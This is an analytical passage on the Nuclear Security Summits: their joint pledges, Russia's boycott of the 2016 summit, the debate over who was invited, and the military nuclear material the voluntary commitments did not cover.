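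### A deadline compared with a working group

Many other joint pledges were just as hard to assess. In the *Joint Statement on Enhancing the Security of the Maritime Supply Chain* (2014), published on govinfo as part of the official American record, thirteen states declared their intent "to seek enhanced measures" against radioactive material in shipping. A government could keep that pledge for years without finding any such measures.

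By contrast, the 2012 pledge to support a European switch to medical isotopes made without HEU had a deadline of 2015. The switch depended largely on two producers, one Belgian and one Dutch, which together made about half of the world's molybdenum-99, an isotope used in millions of medical scans.

Before the Hague summit, a research group at the University of Texas drew attention to delays at the Dutch plant, whose owner had moved its own target to 2017. The group blamed the delays on the company's refusal of American money and technical help. Dutch and American officials denied this and said the engineering was difficult. Belgium missed the date as well. The deadline allowed a few academics to notice the delay and make two governments explain it, though it did not make the conversion happen on time. The dispute also showed that government pledges are weak when a private company has to do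 the work.

The pledge on transport security had no comparable target. Japan led a group with Britain, France, South Korea and the United States. The group met in Tokyo in November 2013 to work through an imagined incident. The same five states signed a new version of the pledge in 2014 and planned another exercise, on air and rail transport. They also agreed to exchange information about their regulations and to encourage research. Officials may have learned something useful from these meetings, but nobody outside the group could tell whether any shipment had become harder to steal.

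Cann and colleagues conclude that the more successful joint pledges had clear goals and plans for follow-up. This is probably right, though success is also easier to recognise when a group has defined it. The states that joined the isotope pledge missed their goal even though it was clear.

### From summit statement to IAEA circular

The hosts knew that joint pledges would have no audience once the summits ended. On 9 October 2014 the Netherlands therefore asked the IAEA, on behalf of all 35 signatories, to send the implementation pledge to every member state. The agency published it later that month as information circular INFCIRC/869, after which any IAEA member could subscribe by letter.

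Other groups used the same route. The United Nations (2014) had already published a joint statement on Security Council Resolution 1540 as a Security Council document that May, at Canada's request. A 2016 pledge to reduce civilian use of HEU became INFCIRC/912 and included a form for states to report their stocks and progress. NTI counts 22 signatories at the summit, while Hiroshima for Peace counts 21 participants in the circular. In a later edition, Hiroshima for Peace identified only Australia and Norway, among the countries it surveys, as having used the form.

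Publishing a pledge this way made it easy to find and gave it an official number, but it gave the IAEA no authority over the signatories. In its report for the year to June 2025, the IAEA repeats that responsibility for nuclear security "rests entirely" with each state. Nobody at the agency had the job of asking subscribers for results or persuading others to join.

By March 2015 several IAEA members had shown interest in the implementation pledge, and some signatories were considering an information session for them. But the lack of subscribers from outside the summits is understandable, since those governments had not helped to write the text. Subscribing meant accepting foreign reviewers and possibly new regulations, and it did not bring a meeting with the US president. Many also had no weapons-usable material, although the sections on radioactive sources applied to almost every state.

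Some states that had not attended any of the summits were still willing to endorse a joint statement. In March 2020 the Netherlands collected signatures for a general statement on nuclear security, and the IAEA's *Communication Dated 23 March 2020* (2020) lists four of these states, Burkina Faso, Costa Rica, Ghana and Iraq, among those that endorsed it. A general statement at an IAEA meeting committed them to much less than a promise to change how they guarded their facilities.

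Switzerland's decision to join the 2014 pledge suggests that large meetings could still prompt a government to act. It had supported several other joint pledges at the last summit, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report* (2016), but not this one. It announced its subscription at an IAEA conference on nuclear security in 2020, as a "visible sign of our commitment".

### The case for and against pledging in groups

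One objection to joint pledges is that they attract the states that need them least. Cann and colleagues, who mostly admire the method, concede that it lets less motivated countries "fall through the cracks". In one of the 2014 statements, for example, twelve countries celebrated having no HEU and encouraged others to follow them. Eight had eliminated theirs since 2009, and the other four, Denmark, Georgia, South Korea and Sweden, had none before the summits began. The statement required nothing new of its signatories and put little pressure on anyone else.

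A stricter text could also drive supporters away. In 2012 a group of states signed a fairly general statement on radioactive sources. The 2014 version included a promise to secure all the most dangerous sources by 2016, and nine of the earlier signatories, including Finland, Poland and Spain, did not sign it. Cann and colleagues could not establish why these states dropped out. Nine other states signed for the first time, so the group did not shrink.

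A more serious worry is that joint pledges let ambitious governments sign something stronger among themselves instead of arguing with reluctant states over the communiqué. This may have happened at times, but the communiqué was unlikely to be strong anyway, since the 2010 text, written before joint pledges existed, was also weak. Joint pledges also did not divide the participants into two fixed camps. Pakistan refused to sign the implementation pledge but joined the 2014 pledge on training centres, and its centre held a course for eight countries that December.

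Supporters of the method answer that a group can set a standard that others later accept. Herbach argued in 2014 that broader support for the IAEA guidelines would make it harder for other states to justify a different approach. He hoped that the four nuclear-armed states outside the pledge would join by the next summit, and two of them, China and India, did. According to Malin and Roth, neither had been open to such initiatives before. If the 35 states had waited for unanimity in 2014, China and India would probably have had no text to accept two years later.

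It is less clear that the example of the 35 persuaded them. China had been working with the United States since 2010 on a nuclear security training centre, which opened in time for the last summit. At that summit, the two governments also agreed to hold annual talks on nuclear security. China may have subscribed mainly because of this relationship. It also announced that it would host an IAEA peer review and signed the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Cyber Security* (2016). India was not among the twelve states that announced reviews.

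Of the 18 participants that did not subscribe in 2014, 14 have still not done so, as far as public records show. Pakistan and Russia refused in 2016. Russia and the United States together hold roughly 80 percent of the world's weapons-usable material, so a standard that Russia rejects does not cover a very large share of the material the summits were meant to protect.

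## The guest list and Russia's boycott of 2016

Russia's refusal to join the implementation pledge in March 2014 was part of a wider withdrawal. That October it told Washington that it would not help prepare the 2016 summit, and it was the only state from the Hague meeting that did not attend. Russian officials complained that a small group of states, assembled by the United States, was writing plans for organisations with many more members. Some governments that were never invited resented the summits for a similar reason.

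### From about twenty guests to fifty-three

American officials first had a meeting of around 20 countries in mind, according to CSIS. By April 2010 the list had grown to 47, including the United States. Tobey calls the summit the largest gathering of leaders since the founding conference of the United Nations in 1945.

The organisers had competing aims. Holgate writes in The Foreign Service Journal that Obama hoped for a real conversation, so the guests had to be few and each had to have a stake in the subject. But her team also wanted the summit to cover nearly all the world's weapons-usable material and include guests from every continent. "We couldn't invite every single country that has any nuclear connectivity," she said in 2010, as quoted by BASIC. The team looked for a mix of regions, of states with and without nuclear weapons, and of large and small nuclear programmes.

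Holgate says the chosen countries held more than 98 percent of the material. This explains few of the invitations, because Russia and the United States alone hold roughly 80 percent of it. New Zealand, which had no fissile material, attended all four summits, while Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan, which still had HEU in April 2010, attended none. Their stocks were tiny compared with those of Russia and the United States, but a bomb takes only tens of kilograms, so a country's share of the world total is a poor guide to the risk of theft.

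Countries could attend only by invitation. North Korea, the only nuclear-armed state missing from the first summit, was never invited, and neither was Iran. BASIC thinks Washington did not want spoilers. Belarus lost its chance by refusing to give up its uranium. Bulgaria wanted to come in 2010, but the Americans did not invite it, and CSIS says the same happened to many other countries. Hungary still had highly enriched uranium in 2010, which should have made it an obvious guest by the organisers' own reasoning, but it had to wait until the Korean hosts widened the list in 2012.

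North Korea's absence left a real danger unaddressed. The Russian arms control expert Alexey Arbatov warned in an interview that if the North Korean state collapsed, its nuclear material and expertise could reach criminals and terrorists (Arbatov and Koshkin, 2016, *Russia Might Be the First Casualty if Nuclear Terrorism Becomes Reality*). But a North Korean delegation would probably have turned any meeting into an argument about the country's weapons.

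### Iran's conference in Tehran

Four days after the Washington summit closed, Iran opened its own conference under the slogan "Nuclear Energy for All, Nuclear Weapons for No One". It had invited about 60 countries, and 35 had said they would send delegations as of two days before the opening. Iraq, Lebanon and Syria sent their foreign ministers.

Iran's foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, said that the Washington meeting had discussed how to protect nuclear material, while the Tehran meeting would emphasise disarmament. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad proposed that the IAEA suspend states that had used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, above all the United States. He also wanted an independent international group to oversee disarmament. Several speakers demanded that Israel, which had been a guest in Washington, join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

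Iran had obvious reasons to draw attention to disarmament instead, since other governments suspected that it was seeking a bomb. But several of Washington's guests made the same complaint about disarmament before the Seoul summit and held up the communiqué until the last days.

China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Turkey all attended the Washington summit and sent delegations to Tehran days later, evidently seeing no need to choose between the two. At the Tehran meeting, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called on Iran to do more to reassure other countries about its nuclear programme.

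### Russia's path out of the series

Dmitry Medvedev represented Russia as president in 2010 and 2012. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov went to The Hague in 2014, the month Russia annexed Crimea. Vladimir Putin never attended. Washington had offered to let Moscow host the second summit, and the Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia-US Nuclear Cooperation Implodes* reports that Russia declined in favour of Seoul. Not having hosted mattered later because the plan for the last summit gave the earlier hosts a leading role.

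Under that plan, five working groups would prepare documents on how states should continue the summits' work in five existing bodies: the IAEA, the United Nations, Interpol, the Global Partnership and the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. Russia told the Americans in mid-October 2014 that it would not take part. Later that month, it was the only one of the 53 states to miss a planning session in Washington (Reif and Horner, 2014, *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting*).

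American officials at first confirmed only that Russia had missed the session. VOA suggested they were giving Moscow a chance to change its mind, but Russian officials accused Washington of trying to pressure them by leaking the decision. On 5 November the Russian Foreign Ministry published its reasons, and the same day the ambassador in Washington, Sergey Kislyak, told reporters that Russia did not plan to attend the summit either.

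### What Russian officials objected to

In the November statement, which TASS reported at length, the ministry argued that states had carried out most of their earlier commitments and that the summits had practically exhausted their agenda. It also objected that the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands would have special rights as past hosts, while most other participants would have no part in drafting the final documents. It objected most strongly to the five plans, because "working groups of limited composition formed in arbitrary form" would be preparing documents for the IAEA and the United Nations, which it said had more expertise and democratic procedures of their own.

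*Russia to Boycott 2016 Nuclear Security Summit* (Bradley and Jacobson, 2014) reports that the ministry also complained that the United States wanted a privileged role although it had not ratified the 2005 Amendment or the convention on nuclear terrorism. The charge of hypocrisy was fair at the time. The United States ratified the Amendment nine months later, but Russia still did not return.

Russian officials repeated the main arguments up to the last day of the summit. In January 2016 the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that no pending "breakthrough decisions" required heads of government, according to Interfax's *Russia to take no part in Nuclear Security Summit in Washington* (2016). She also complained that the summits imposed the "opinions of a limited group of states" on international bodies, RFE/RL's *Russia Won't Attend Nuclear Security Summit In Washington* (2016)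 reported. The News Nigeria's *Russia explains absence at US Nuclear summit* (2016) reported that Lavrov said on the summit's last day that Russia would join only events in which participants worked as equals and agreed the final documents together.

Putin gave his account on 7 April, at a media forum in St Petersburg. He said that Obama had invited him personally and that he had not been against going, but his nuclear experts and the Foreign Ministry had advised him not to. The Kremlin's *TRANSCRIPT* (2016) records two reasons. The first was that the organisers had offered Russia a place in only one of the five drafting groups, which Putin considered unacceptable for "a big nuclear power like Russia". The second concerned an agreement under which Russia and the United States would each destroy 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium. He said Russia had built the necessary plants, but the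 Americans now wanted to dilute and store their share, which would let them recover it later.

The plutonium dispute cannot explain Russia's original decision. Putin said the Americans had announced their change of plan "only recently", but Russia had withdrawn from the preparations a year and a half earlier. At most, the dispute gave him another reason not to reconsider.

### Did a select group give orders to the IAEA?

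Other governments shared some of the objections to the drafting process, as officials from several countries confirmed to Reif and Horner in 2014. Holgate replied that planning meetings existed to air and settle such objections. A European official told the two reporters that there were already new proposals and that "nothing is set in stone at this stage". The other dissatisfied states stayed and negotiated, but Russia left in October 2014 and so gave up its chance to change the plan while it was still a draft.

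The summits' documents were not binding. The 2016 communiqué (Nuclear Security Summit, 2016) described the five action plans as voluntary and addressed them to the participants, who would carry them out as members of the organizations the plans covered. IAEA members outside the summit took on no obligation.

Even so, the objection had some force. When some fifty governments arrive at an IAEA meeting with an agreed plan, they can set the terms of the discussion, and other members have to respond to a text they had no chance to influence. The Americans had gone outside the United Nations partly to avoid its slow negotiations. States that relied on those negotiations to protect their interests had reason to object when the results came back as a finished programme.

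Russia had influence as well as principle at stake. It has a veto in the UN Security Council and long-standing influence at the IAEA, but at a summit organised by the United States it was one of more than fifty guests. Russian analysts quoted by the Eurasia Daily Monitor thought the summits were meant to get around both advantages.

### Ukraine and the earlier decline

Ryabkov denied that the conflict over Ukraine had prompted the decision. He also said Russia would not recognise any of the summit's decisions as legitimate. Some Russian commentators nevertheless explained the boycott as retaliation for American sanctions. The Moscow Times reported that, according to a diplomat familiar with Moscow's position, Russia already had reservations at the Hague summit and the "changed political atmosphere" added to them. Gary Samore, the former American sherpa, thought Russia might still attend if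 there was a political settlement in Ukraine.

Arbatov called the boycott a gesture of frustration with American policy. In his view, the Kremlin chose nuclear security because Obama cared about it, so a boycott would cause him trouble. Tobey also cites Obama and Putin's poor personal relationship. Leaders had come in 2010 because the summit was Obama's project, but by 2016 this was a reason for Putin to refuse.

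Cooperation was already declining before Russia annexed Crimea. Russia decided in 2012 to end the original Cooperative Threat Reduction agreement and accepted only a narrower replacement in 2013. Kenneth Luongo, a former adviser to the US energy secretary, told Reif and Horner that the missed planning session was another step in Russia's decision to "wind down cooperation". Russia had grown richer and more assertive since the 1990s, and probably no longer wanted American specialists at its nuclear sites.

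Russia and the United States founded the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism together and led it as equals. In June 2015, with the war in Ukraine unresolved, Russia chose to remain as co-chair, according to the Arms Control Association (2016). The quarrel with Washington that ended Russia's part in the US-led summits therefore did not end its part in a forum it helped to lead. CSIS concludes that shared leadership protects cooperation from bad relations. This is plausible, though the Global Initiative also attracted little publicity, so leaving it would have been a much weaker gesture.

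A combination of these causes most likely explains the boycott. Russia acted when it did because of the crisis over Ukraine, and it targeted the summit because it had lost control over the agenda. Its complaint about drafting was probably sincere, but a government that wanted to stay could have bargained over it, as others did.

### What the boycott cost

Russia holds more fissile material than any other country. Russia and the United States together hold about 80 percent of the world's total, so Russia's share must be more than 40 percent. The states that met in Washington in 2016 therefore held less than 60 percent, compared with more than 98 percent at the earlier summits. Tobey lists reasons to worry about Russia's material, including budget cuts, corruption, organised crime and Islamic extremism.

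The end of direct cooperation between Russia and the United States did more practical damage than Russia's absence from the summit. *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns* (Reif and Horner, 2016) describes Russia's decision in late 2014 to stop most of its nuclear security work with the United States. Russia signed no new contracts for security improvements at its own sites, and the existing ones expired at the end of that year. Both this decision and the boycott came from Russia's break with Washington, and attending a two-day meeting would not have restored the contracts. Still, Putin's attendance would have been an opportunity to raise the subject.

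Russia remained willing to receive uranium from other countries after it stopped accepting American help at home. Russia and the United States had helped to remove HEU from Poland and Kazakhstan in September 2014, weeks before Russia announced its withdrawal, and they removed the last HEU from Uzbekistan a year later. The Arms Control Association reported that talks on more material in Poland, Kazakhstan and Belarus were under way when the last summit opened. Russia took back HEU from 14 countries during the summit series.

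Russia had not been an enthusiastic participant before the boycott. It joined only three joint pledges in three summits. Luongo told Bradley and Jacobson that Russia had been "extremely negative" at the last two and that its absence might allow the others to do more. The results of 2016 give little support to this hope. Matthew Bunn, the Harvard scholar whose work had inspired Obama's four-year goal, found "no firm new nuclear security commitments" in the communiqué. Other governments had also stood in the way by weakening the sentence about leaders' responsibility and refusing to sign the statement on military material.

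Moscow may have hoped, as the Eurasia Daily Monitor suggested, that other countries would join its boycott, but China, India and Kazakhstan all attended. Arbatov believed Russia would be the main loser, because terrorists with nuclear material could reach Russia more easily than they could cross the Atlantic to the United States. Russia also had no say in the five plans it had complained about, although it belonged to several of the bodies they concerned.

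### Resentment among the uninvited

According to CSIS, summit states met resistance when they tried to spread their results through the IAEA, which was supposed to inherit the summits' work. At the agency's ministerial meeting in December 2016, countries that had not attended the summits refused to let the final statement build on summit conclusions, and the statement was weak. Afterwards, diplomats from summit states avoided mentioning the summits directly when they made proposals at the agency, because the connection had become a disadvantage.

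This account comes from one researcher's interviews with diplomats and does not name the countries that refused, but it agrees with other evidence. All 39 known subscribers to the implementation pledge had attended the summits, although any IAEA member could have joined. Holgate writes that the division between North and South over the nuclear threat may have narrowed slightly during the summits and has widened since. In her view, many non-aligned states see nuclear security as a favour to the West.

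It is hard to say how much of this came from the guest list. Some governments would have distrusted an American initiative anyway, and an invitation did not always change their minds. South Africa attended every summit and kept its highly enriched uranium. Egypt and Brazil asked at the summits for attention to military nuclear material. Inviting other developing countries might have softened their resistance, but it would not have resolved the underlying disagreement about disarmament.

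Countries outside the summits still acted on nuclear security. Several ratified the amended Convention in the spring of 2016, when summit governments needed the last few ratifications, and four gave up their HEU during the summit years. These countries were acting under a treaty open to every state or dealing directly with the governments that would take the material. Outsiders resisted when summit states asked them to endorse a text that only summit states had written. A group that wants its results to spread has better prospects if it promotes an instrument already open to every state.

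### Whether fifty was too many

Some participants told CSIS that the final group was too large for the serious discussion the Americans had promised. Tobey agrees that the size limited how widely and deeply leaders could talk, and says most of the real work had to be finished before they met. The size also weakened the case for excluding countries such as Bulgaria to keep the conversation intimate, since the list had already passed forty.

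CSIS argues that inviting more countries would have done little harm. The most substantial promises were pledges by individual countries or groups of countries, which did not need everyone's agreement, so a reluctant newcomer could not have blocked them. With a longer guest list, more leaders would have had something to announce, and fewer governments at the IAEA would have resented being left out.

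This argument is convincing for pledges but less so for the documents that required consensus, because any additional guest could have held up the communiqué. The dispute over disarmament that nearly prevented agreement in Seoul would have been harder to settle if Iran or Cuba had attended. The last summit depended on agreed plans for the five institutions, so consensus mattered even if the communiqués were weak.

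An open summit would also have reduced the organisers' bargaining power. They had used invitations to press Ukraine and Belarus over their uranium, successfully in Ukraine's case, and could not have done so if every country had been invited automatically. They could perhaps have kept this leverage by withholding invitations only from the few states from which they wanted something specific, while admitting countries like Bulgaria that just wanted to attend.

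CSIS recommends that future organisers state openly how they choose participants and why. For the nuclear summits, the simplest rule would have been to invite every state that held weapons-usable material. There were 32 such countries in 2010, so the meeting would have been smaller than the one that took place. The rule would have included Austria and Serbia but excluded New Zealand. It would also have covered North Korea, so the Americans would have had to invite it or explain the exception in public. Holgate's looser criteria spared them that choice but left other governments to guess why they had not been invited.

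A smaller meeting, limited to countries with weapons-usable nuclear material, would also have excluded some useful participants. South Korea hosted the second summit and Jordan led the group on smuggling, though neither country had such material.

In their last communiqué, the leaders promised to seek a broader range of countries for the network of officials that had prepared the summits. The Contact Group, which took over this network, was open to any state that wanted to promote the summit agenda.

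## Military nuclear materials: what voluntary diplomacy left out

The summits' practical work on nuclear material dealt almost entirely with research reactors, isotope plants and civilian stores. Most of the world's weapons-usable material belongs to military programmes, but the leaders' only agreement about that material was that each state was responsible for its own. In 2016 the United States tried to get nuclear-armed states to make a slightly stronger joint pledge, and several refused.

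### How much of the material is military

IPFM estimates that about 1,100 tonnes of HEU and 140 tonnes of separated plutonium were in weapons or available for them at the start of 2025. Together these make up a little over two-thirds of the world total of 1,810 tonnes. Russia has about 88 tonnes of the plutonium and the United States 38.

Critics of the summits usually quote a higher share, 83 percent, from NTI's *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap* (2015), which counted 1,330 tonnes of HEU and 226 tonnes of plutonium outside civilian programmes at the end of 2014. NTI defines military material more broadly than IPFM does, including fuel for submarines and aircraft carriers and material that governments have declared surplus to military needs but have not yet disposed of. By that definition, the military share was still about four-fifths in 2025.

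These figures are rough. The American and British numbers for weapons material rest on official data, but most of the others are outside estimates, "often with large uncertainties", according to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*. NTI put the uncertainty in its 2014 total at plus or minus 140 tonnes, almost four times the world's civilian HEU.

By early 2016, states had recovered or eliminated through the summits about one kilogram of HEU and plutonium for every tonne in military programmes. NTI reports that the largest removal of the series took more than 500 kilograms from the Fast Critical Assembly, a Japanese research facility.

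Measuring by tonnage exaggerates what the summits missed, because a few tens of kilograms at a poorly guarded reactor can be more dangerous than tonnes in a well-guarded vault. But for some countries, the focus on civilian stocks left out nearly all their material. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimates that Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have no separated plutonium outside their weapons programmes. Israel and Pakistan took part in the summits, but the appeals made there to limit civilian plutonium did not affect their stocks.

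### One clause in four communiqués

All four communiqués mention material in weapons. In 2010 the leaders reaffirmed "the fundamental responsibility of States" to secure all nuclear materials, including those used in nuclear weapons, according to the White House text. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Seoul Communiqué* (2012) repeats the clause almost unchanged. In The Hague the leaders added that states should maintain this security "at all times", and they kept that wording in 2016.

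Negotiators in 2010 struggled to agree on any mention of weapons material. The clause they settled on, which held each state responsible for securing "all" its nuclear material, suited both sides. States without nuclear weapons could point to the word "all", while nuclear-armed states could point out that the clause gave other governments no say in how they met their responsibility.

The clause did not describe good protection or require evidence of it. It also added little to existing law. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 had required every state to protect all its nuclear material, including the material in weapons.

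The more specific paragraphs concern civilian uses. The Seoul text encourages states to convert research reactors and isotope production to low-enriched uranium, and to announce by the end of 2013 steps to reduce their use of HEU. It also asks them to consider removing material from facilities that no longer need it, but only where this is "consistent with national security considerations". A government could cite that condition to exclude any military store.

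### The dispute over disarmament in Seoul

Some governments objected that the nuclear-armed states were asking others to give up small civilian stocks while they kept their own weapons. President Zuma of South Africa told the Seoul summit that "only the verifiable and irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons" would ultimately prevent their use. He added that international law allows states to enrich uranium to any level for peaceful purposes, according to SAnews' *Nuclear summit ends with vow to end nuke terrorism risks*. This argument suited Zuma, since South Africa was then refusing to give up its highly enriched uranium, but other countries also complained of unequal treatment.

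The dispute kept the sherpas from settling the communiqué until the last days before the meeting. A draft dated 21 March 2012, five days before the summit opened, included a call for "concrete steps" towards a world without nuclear weapons, but the leaders' final text left it out. According to AFP's *Summit pledges strong action against nuke terrorism* (2012), a South Korean official explained anonymously that some countries were uncomfortable with extending the summit to disarmament.

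The leaders instead reaffirmed their "shared goals of nuclear disarmament, nuclear nonproliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy". The 2010 communiqué names the same three goals in nearly the same words, so the states that wanted more gained nothing from the delay. The 2016 communiqué names them again.

The American organisers had wanted to avoid arguing about disarmament. Holgate writes in the volume by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that they left it to the forums in Geneva and New York that existed for "those increasingly bitter debates". Securing military material is a separate question, since a state can guard its warheads better without giving up any of them, and a state that opposes nuclear weapons still has an interest in keeping them away from thieves. But governments found it hard to discuss security without disarmament, because a nuclear-armed state that agreed to talk about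 protecting its warheads could expect to be asked why it had them.

### The pledge that nuclear-armed states refused

NTI tried to separate the two questions. It gathered a study group of former officers and officials from China, France, Pakistan, Russia, Britain and the United States, who took part in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs were the former British defence secretary Des Browne and the former senators Lugar and Nunn. In November 2015, four months before the last summit, NTI proposed a joint pledge with three parts:

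1. Each signatory would reaffirm its duty under Resolution 1540 to account for and protect all its nuclear material.
2. It would protect military material at least as well as the IAEA recommends for civilian material.
3. It would describe steps of its own choice to reassure other countries, such as exercises, new regulations or exchanges of experience.

None of this required states to admit foreign inspectors, publish the size of their stocks or give up any weapons. But NTI reported after the summit that "several countries were unwilling to sign even this modest statement".

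*Coming Full Circle* (Gill, 2020), a chapter of a book on the summits, describes two efforts to cover all nuclear material, including military material. Switzerland argued for this openly within the summit process, while the United States quietly led an attempt to get nuclear-armed states to make a joint pledge. Both efforts failed. The five action plans for existing institutions also omitted military material, although NTI thought the United Nations plan would have been a natural place for it because of Resolution 1540.

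NTI does not name the states that refused or explain why they did. Russia was absent, so a pledge by all the others would still have left out the country with the most material. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons and could hardly have signed as a nuclear-armed state. The quarrel in Seoul suggests that governments may also have feared that even a mild first statement about military stocks would lead to requests for more.

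Three states volunteered some information. The United States and Britain described how they protect their military material. Pakistan stated that it had secured its nuclear materials and "all related facilities" in "all places", which NTI reads as possibly including military ones. The United States also declassified its total HEU inventory, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* (2016). The United States and Britain had published such information before, so the summit probably prompted disclosures from states that were already fairly open.

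### Submarine fuel and zones without HEU

NTI had also hoped that states in Latin America and in Central and Eastern Europe would pledge in 2016 to establish regional zones free of HEU, but neither group did. Argentina had just diluted the last HEU in Latin America, so the states there could have made the pledge without giving up any material.

NTI gives no reason for this failure. Naval fuel is one likely obstacle, because HEU can power submarines as well as research reactors. Members of a zone that banned all HEU would lose the option of using it in a future submarine, but if the zone banned only civilian HEU, a member could still acquire bomb-grade uranium and call it naval fuel. The zones NTI proposed covered only civilian HEU, as does the 2016 joint pledge by 22 states, which applies to HEU "in civilian applications".

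The existing nuclear navies' use of HEU also weakens the case for giving it up. American officials spent decades persuading research reactor operators to manage without HEU, but American submarines and aircraft carriers run on it. India also produces it for naval reactors. In 2016 the United States announced that it would study whether its navy could use low-enriched fuel. But SIPRI reports that in September 2025 the US Department of Energy awarded a contract for a pilot enrichment plant whose products will include HEU for naval reactors.

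### What voluntary commitments could not supply

The summits left the world without a common standard for protecting nuclear material. The amended Convention covers only civilian material, and the IAEA's guidance lets each state decide whether to apply it to anything else. Resolution 1540 is binding and covers all nuclear material, but it requires only "appropriate effective" protection and, as Malin and Roth point out, does not define the phrase. Two states could therefore guard the same kind of material very differently and both claim to comply.

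The summits also did not provide for any outside check. International safeguards inspectors count nuclear material, but they cover very little of the world's highly enriched uranium. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, safeguards cover the 4 tonnes in states without nuclear weapons and 3.8 tonnes in France, out of about 1,240 tonnes worldwide.

Much civilian material in nuclear-armed states is also outside international safeguards. Governments declared about 379 tonnes of civilian plutonium for the end of 2024, and only about 146 tonnes of it were under safeguards, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Other countries have to trust the owner's promise not to use the rest for military purposes.

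States that stopped cooperating faced little or no penalty. China used to report its civilian plutonium to the IAEA each year. It declared 40.9 kilograms for 2016 and has not reported since, though it has been building new plants that can separate far more. Only Australia and Norway have reported their stocks under the 2016 pledge on civilian HEU, according to SIPRI, and together they declared less than 7 kilograms.

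Belarus is the clearest case of a government that was penalised for breaking its word, as it was not invited to the Seoul summit. The organisers did not apply this penalty to governments that took part in the summits. The United States missed its target for converting reactors but still hosted the next summit in Washington. After the summits ended in 2016, organisers could no longer penalise governments by withholding invitations.

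Voluntary appeals were weakest where a state had commercial or political reasons to keep producing. On plutonium, the leaders never did more than ask states to keep stocks to a minimum, and each state could decide how much it needed. The estimated world stock of separated plutonium grew from 507 tonnes at the end of 2014 to about 570 tonnes ten years later. Most of it is civilian, so the summits' focus on the civilian sector did not solve this problem either.

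### What the critics wanted instead

NTI wanted a global system that would cover all weapons-usable material and hold every site to international standards. States would show one another that their protection worked, and reduce their stocks where they could. NTI had developed this plan with outside experts and officials from 29 countries.

In its 2015 report, NTI suggested ways for a government to reassure others about its military material without revealing weak points. The government could publish total quantities, as the United States did for plutonium in 2012, or release the non-sensitive parts of an accident investigation. Foreign reviewers could visit under rules that limit what they see. If a site was too secret for such visits, a trusted scientist from the country itself or an ally could inspect it and vouch for its security. NTI also proposed a working group in which the organisations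 that guard military material would train together and compare methods.

Some of these steps are easier than they sound, because armies do not hold all the military material. In the United States, civilian contractors run the facilities that store surplus and bulk material. Visiting one of these facilities would reveal much less about American forces than visiting a missile base.

Malin and Roth thought a binding standard was "unfortunately out of reach for the present". They suggested that a group of willing states draw up security principles for all their weapons, HEU and plutonium, and invite others to join. Each member would promise well-armed guards, protection against insiders, accurate accounting and realistic tests in which a mock enemy attacks the site.

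The critics mostly proposed extending the summits' voluntary method to military stocks. Their plans would have produced a clearer standard and more information, but a government could still have declined to take part, as several had just done.

### The case for starting with civilian material

Mishra (2016), in *Nuclear Security Summits*, gives the usual defence of the summits' focus on civilian HEU. This material was generally thought to be the most vulnerable to theft, while military assets were "relatively better guarded".

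NTI's reasoning partly supports him. NTI argues that terrorists will look for the least protected site, whether its material is civilian or military. If that site was a university reactor in 2010, the summits were right to begin there. The argument for adding military stocks grew stronger as such reactors closed or changed fuel, because a larger share of the remaining weak sites could then be military.

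Governments also have reasonable grounds for secrecy. A published account of patrols, alarms and storage rooms would help an attacker, and for deployed weapons it could also help an enemy state. NTI accepts that security has to come before openness. The 2016 communiqué leaves each government to balance the two, referring to steps that leaders "choose to take" visibly "while protecting sensitive information".

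Still, secrecy does not rule out all cooperation. The United States has shared information on the security of military material with Britain, France and Russia under special arrangements. In 2014 it hosted the British and French to exchange methods. Sharing is much easier among small groups of states like these, which had a history of working together, than it would be at a summit of more than fifty.

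The strongest argument for the summits' restraint is that China, India, Pakistan and Russia might all have stayed away if the 2010 invitation had required states to accept rules for their weapons material. Nobody can prove this, but nuclear-armed states later refused a text that let them choose their own measures, and they would surely have liked a compulsory one less. Without those four countries, the summits would have lost Russia's help in taking back HEU from other countries, and later the Chinese and Indian decisions to join the implementation pledge.

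This argument is a better reason for leaving military rules out of the first summit than for making so little progress by the fourth. States could have discussed military material in a separate group without making that a condition of attending the summits. They attempted this with the 2016 pledge, but only at the last summit.

### Lapses at military sites

Several known incidents cast doubt on the claim that military material is safe in its owners' hands. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them across the country. The weapons then sat unguarded on a runway for 36 hours, according to NTI's *Military Materials Security Study Group*.

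In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores thousands of kilograms of HEU. They spent nearly an hour and a half on the grounds before a guard arrested them. In NTI's *The Importance of Securing Military Materials*, analyst Samantha Pitts-Kiefer asks what armed terrorists with an insider's help could have done there.

The following year, British investigators looked into as many as 50 police officers suspected of sleeping on duty or skipping patrols at Burghfield, where Britain assembles its warheads. In the United States, missile launch officers were caught asleep with the blast door of their control capsule open.

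The incidents at Y-12, at Burghfield and with the missile crew show that large budgets and strict rules cannot guarantee alert staff, and that a government can be wrong about how well its own sites are protected. But NTI concedes that nobody was in a position to steal nuclear material in any of these cases, so they do not refute the claim that military sites are better guarded than civilian ones. Some civilian sites had no armed guards in 2016.

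All four incidents took place in the United States or Britain, two of the more open nuclear-armed states. The lack of similar reports from Russia, China or Pakistan may mean that their guards are better, or only that their governments publish less. Other countries cannot tell which, and this is the best argument for some form of outside reassurance.

The aftermath of the Y-12 break-in also suggests that a government can admit failures without helping thieves. The US Department of Energy's inspector general published a report on the faults he found in equipment, communication and procedures. NTI considers the report useful to nuclear operators in other countries.

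### Whether binding terms would have held

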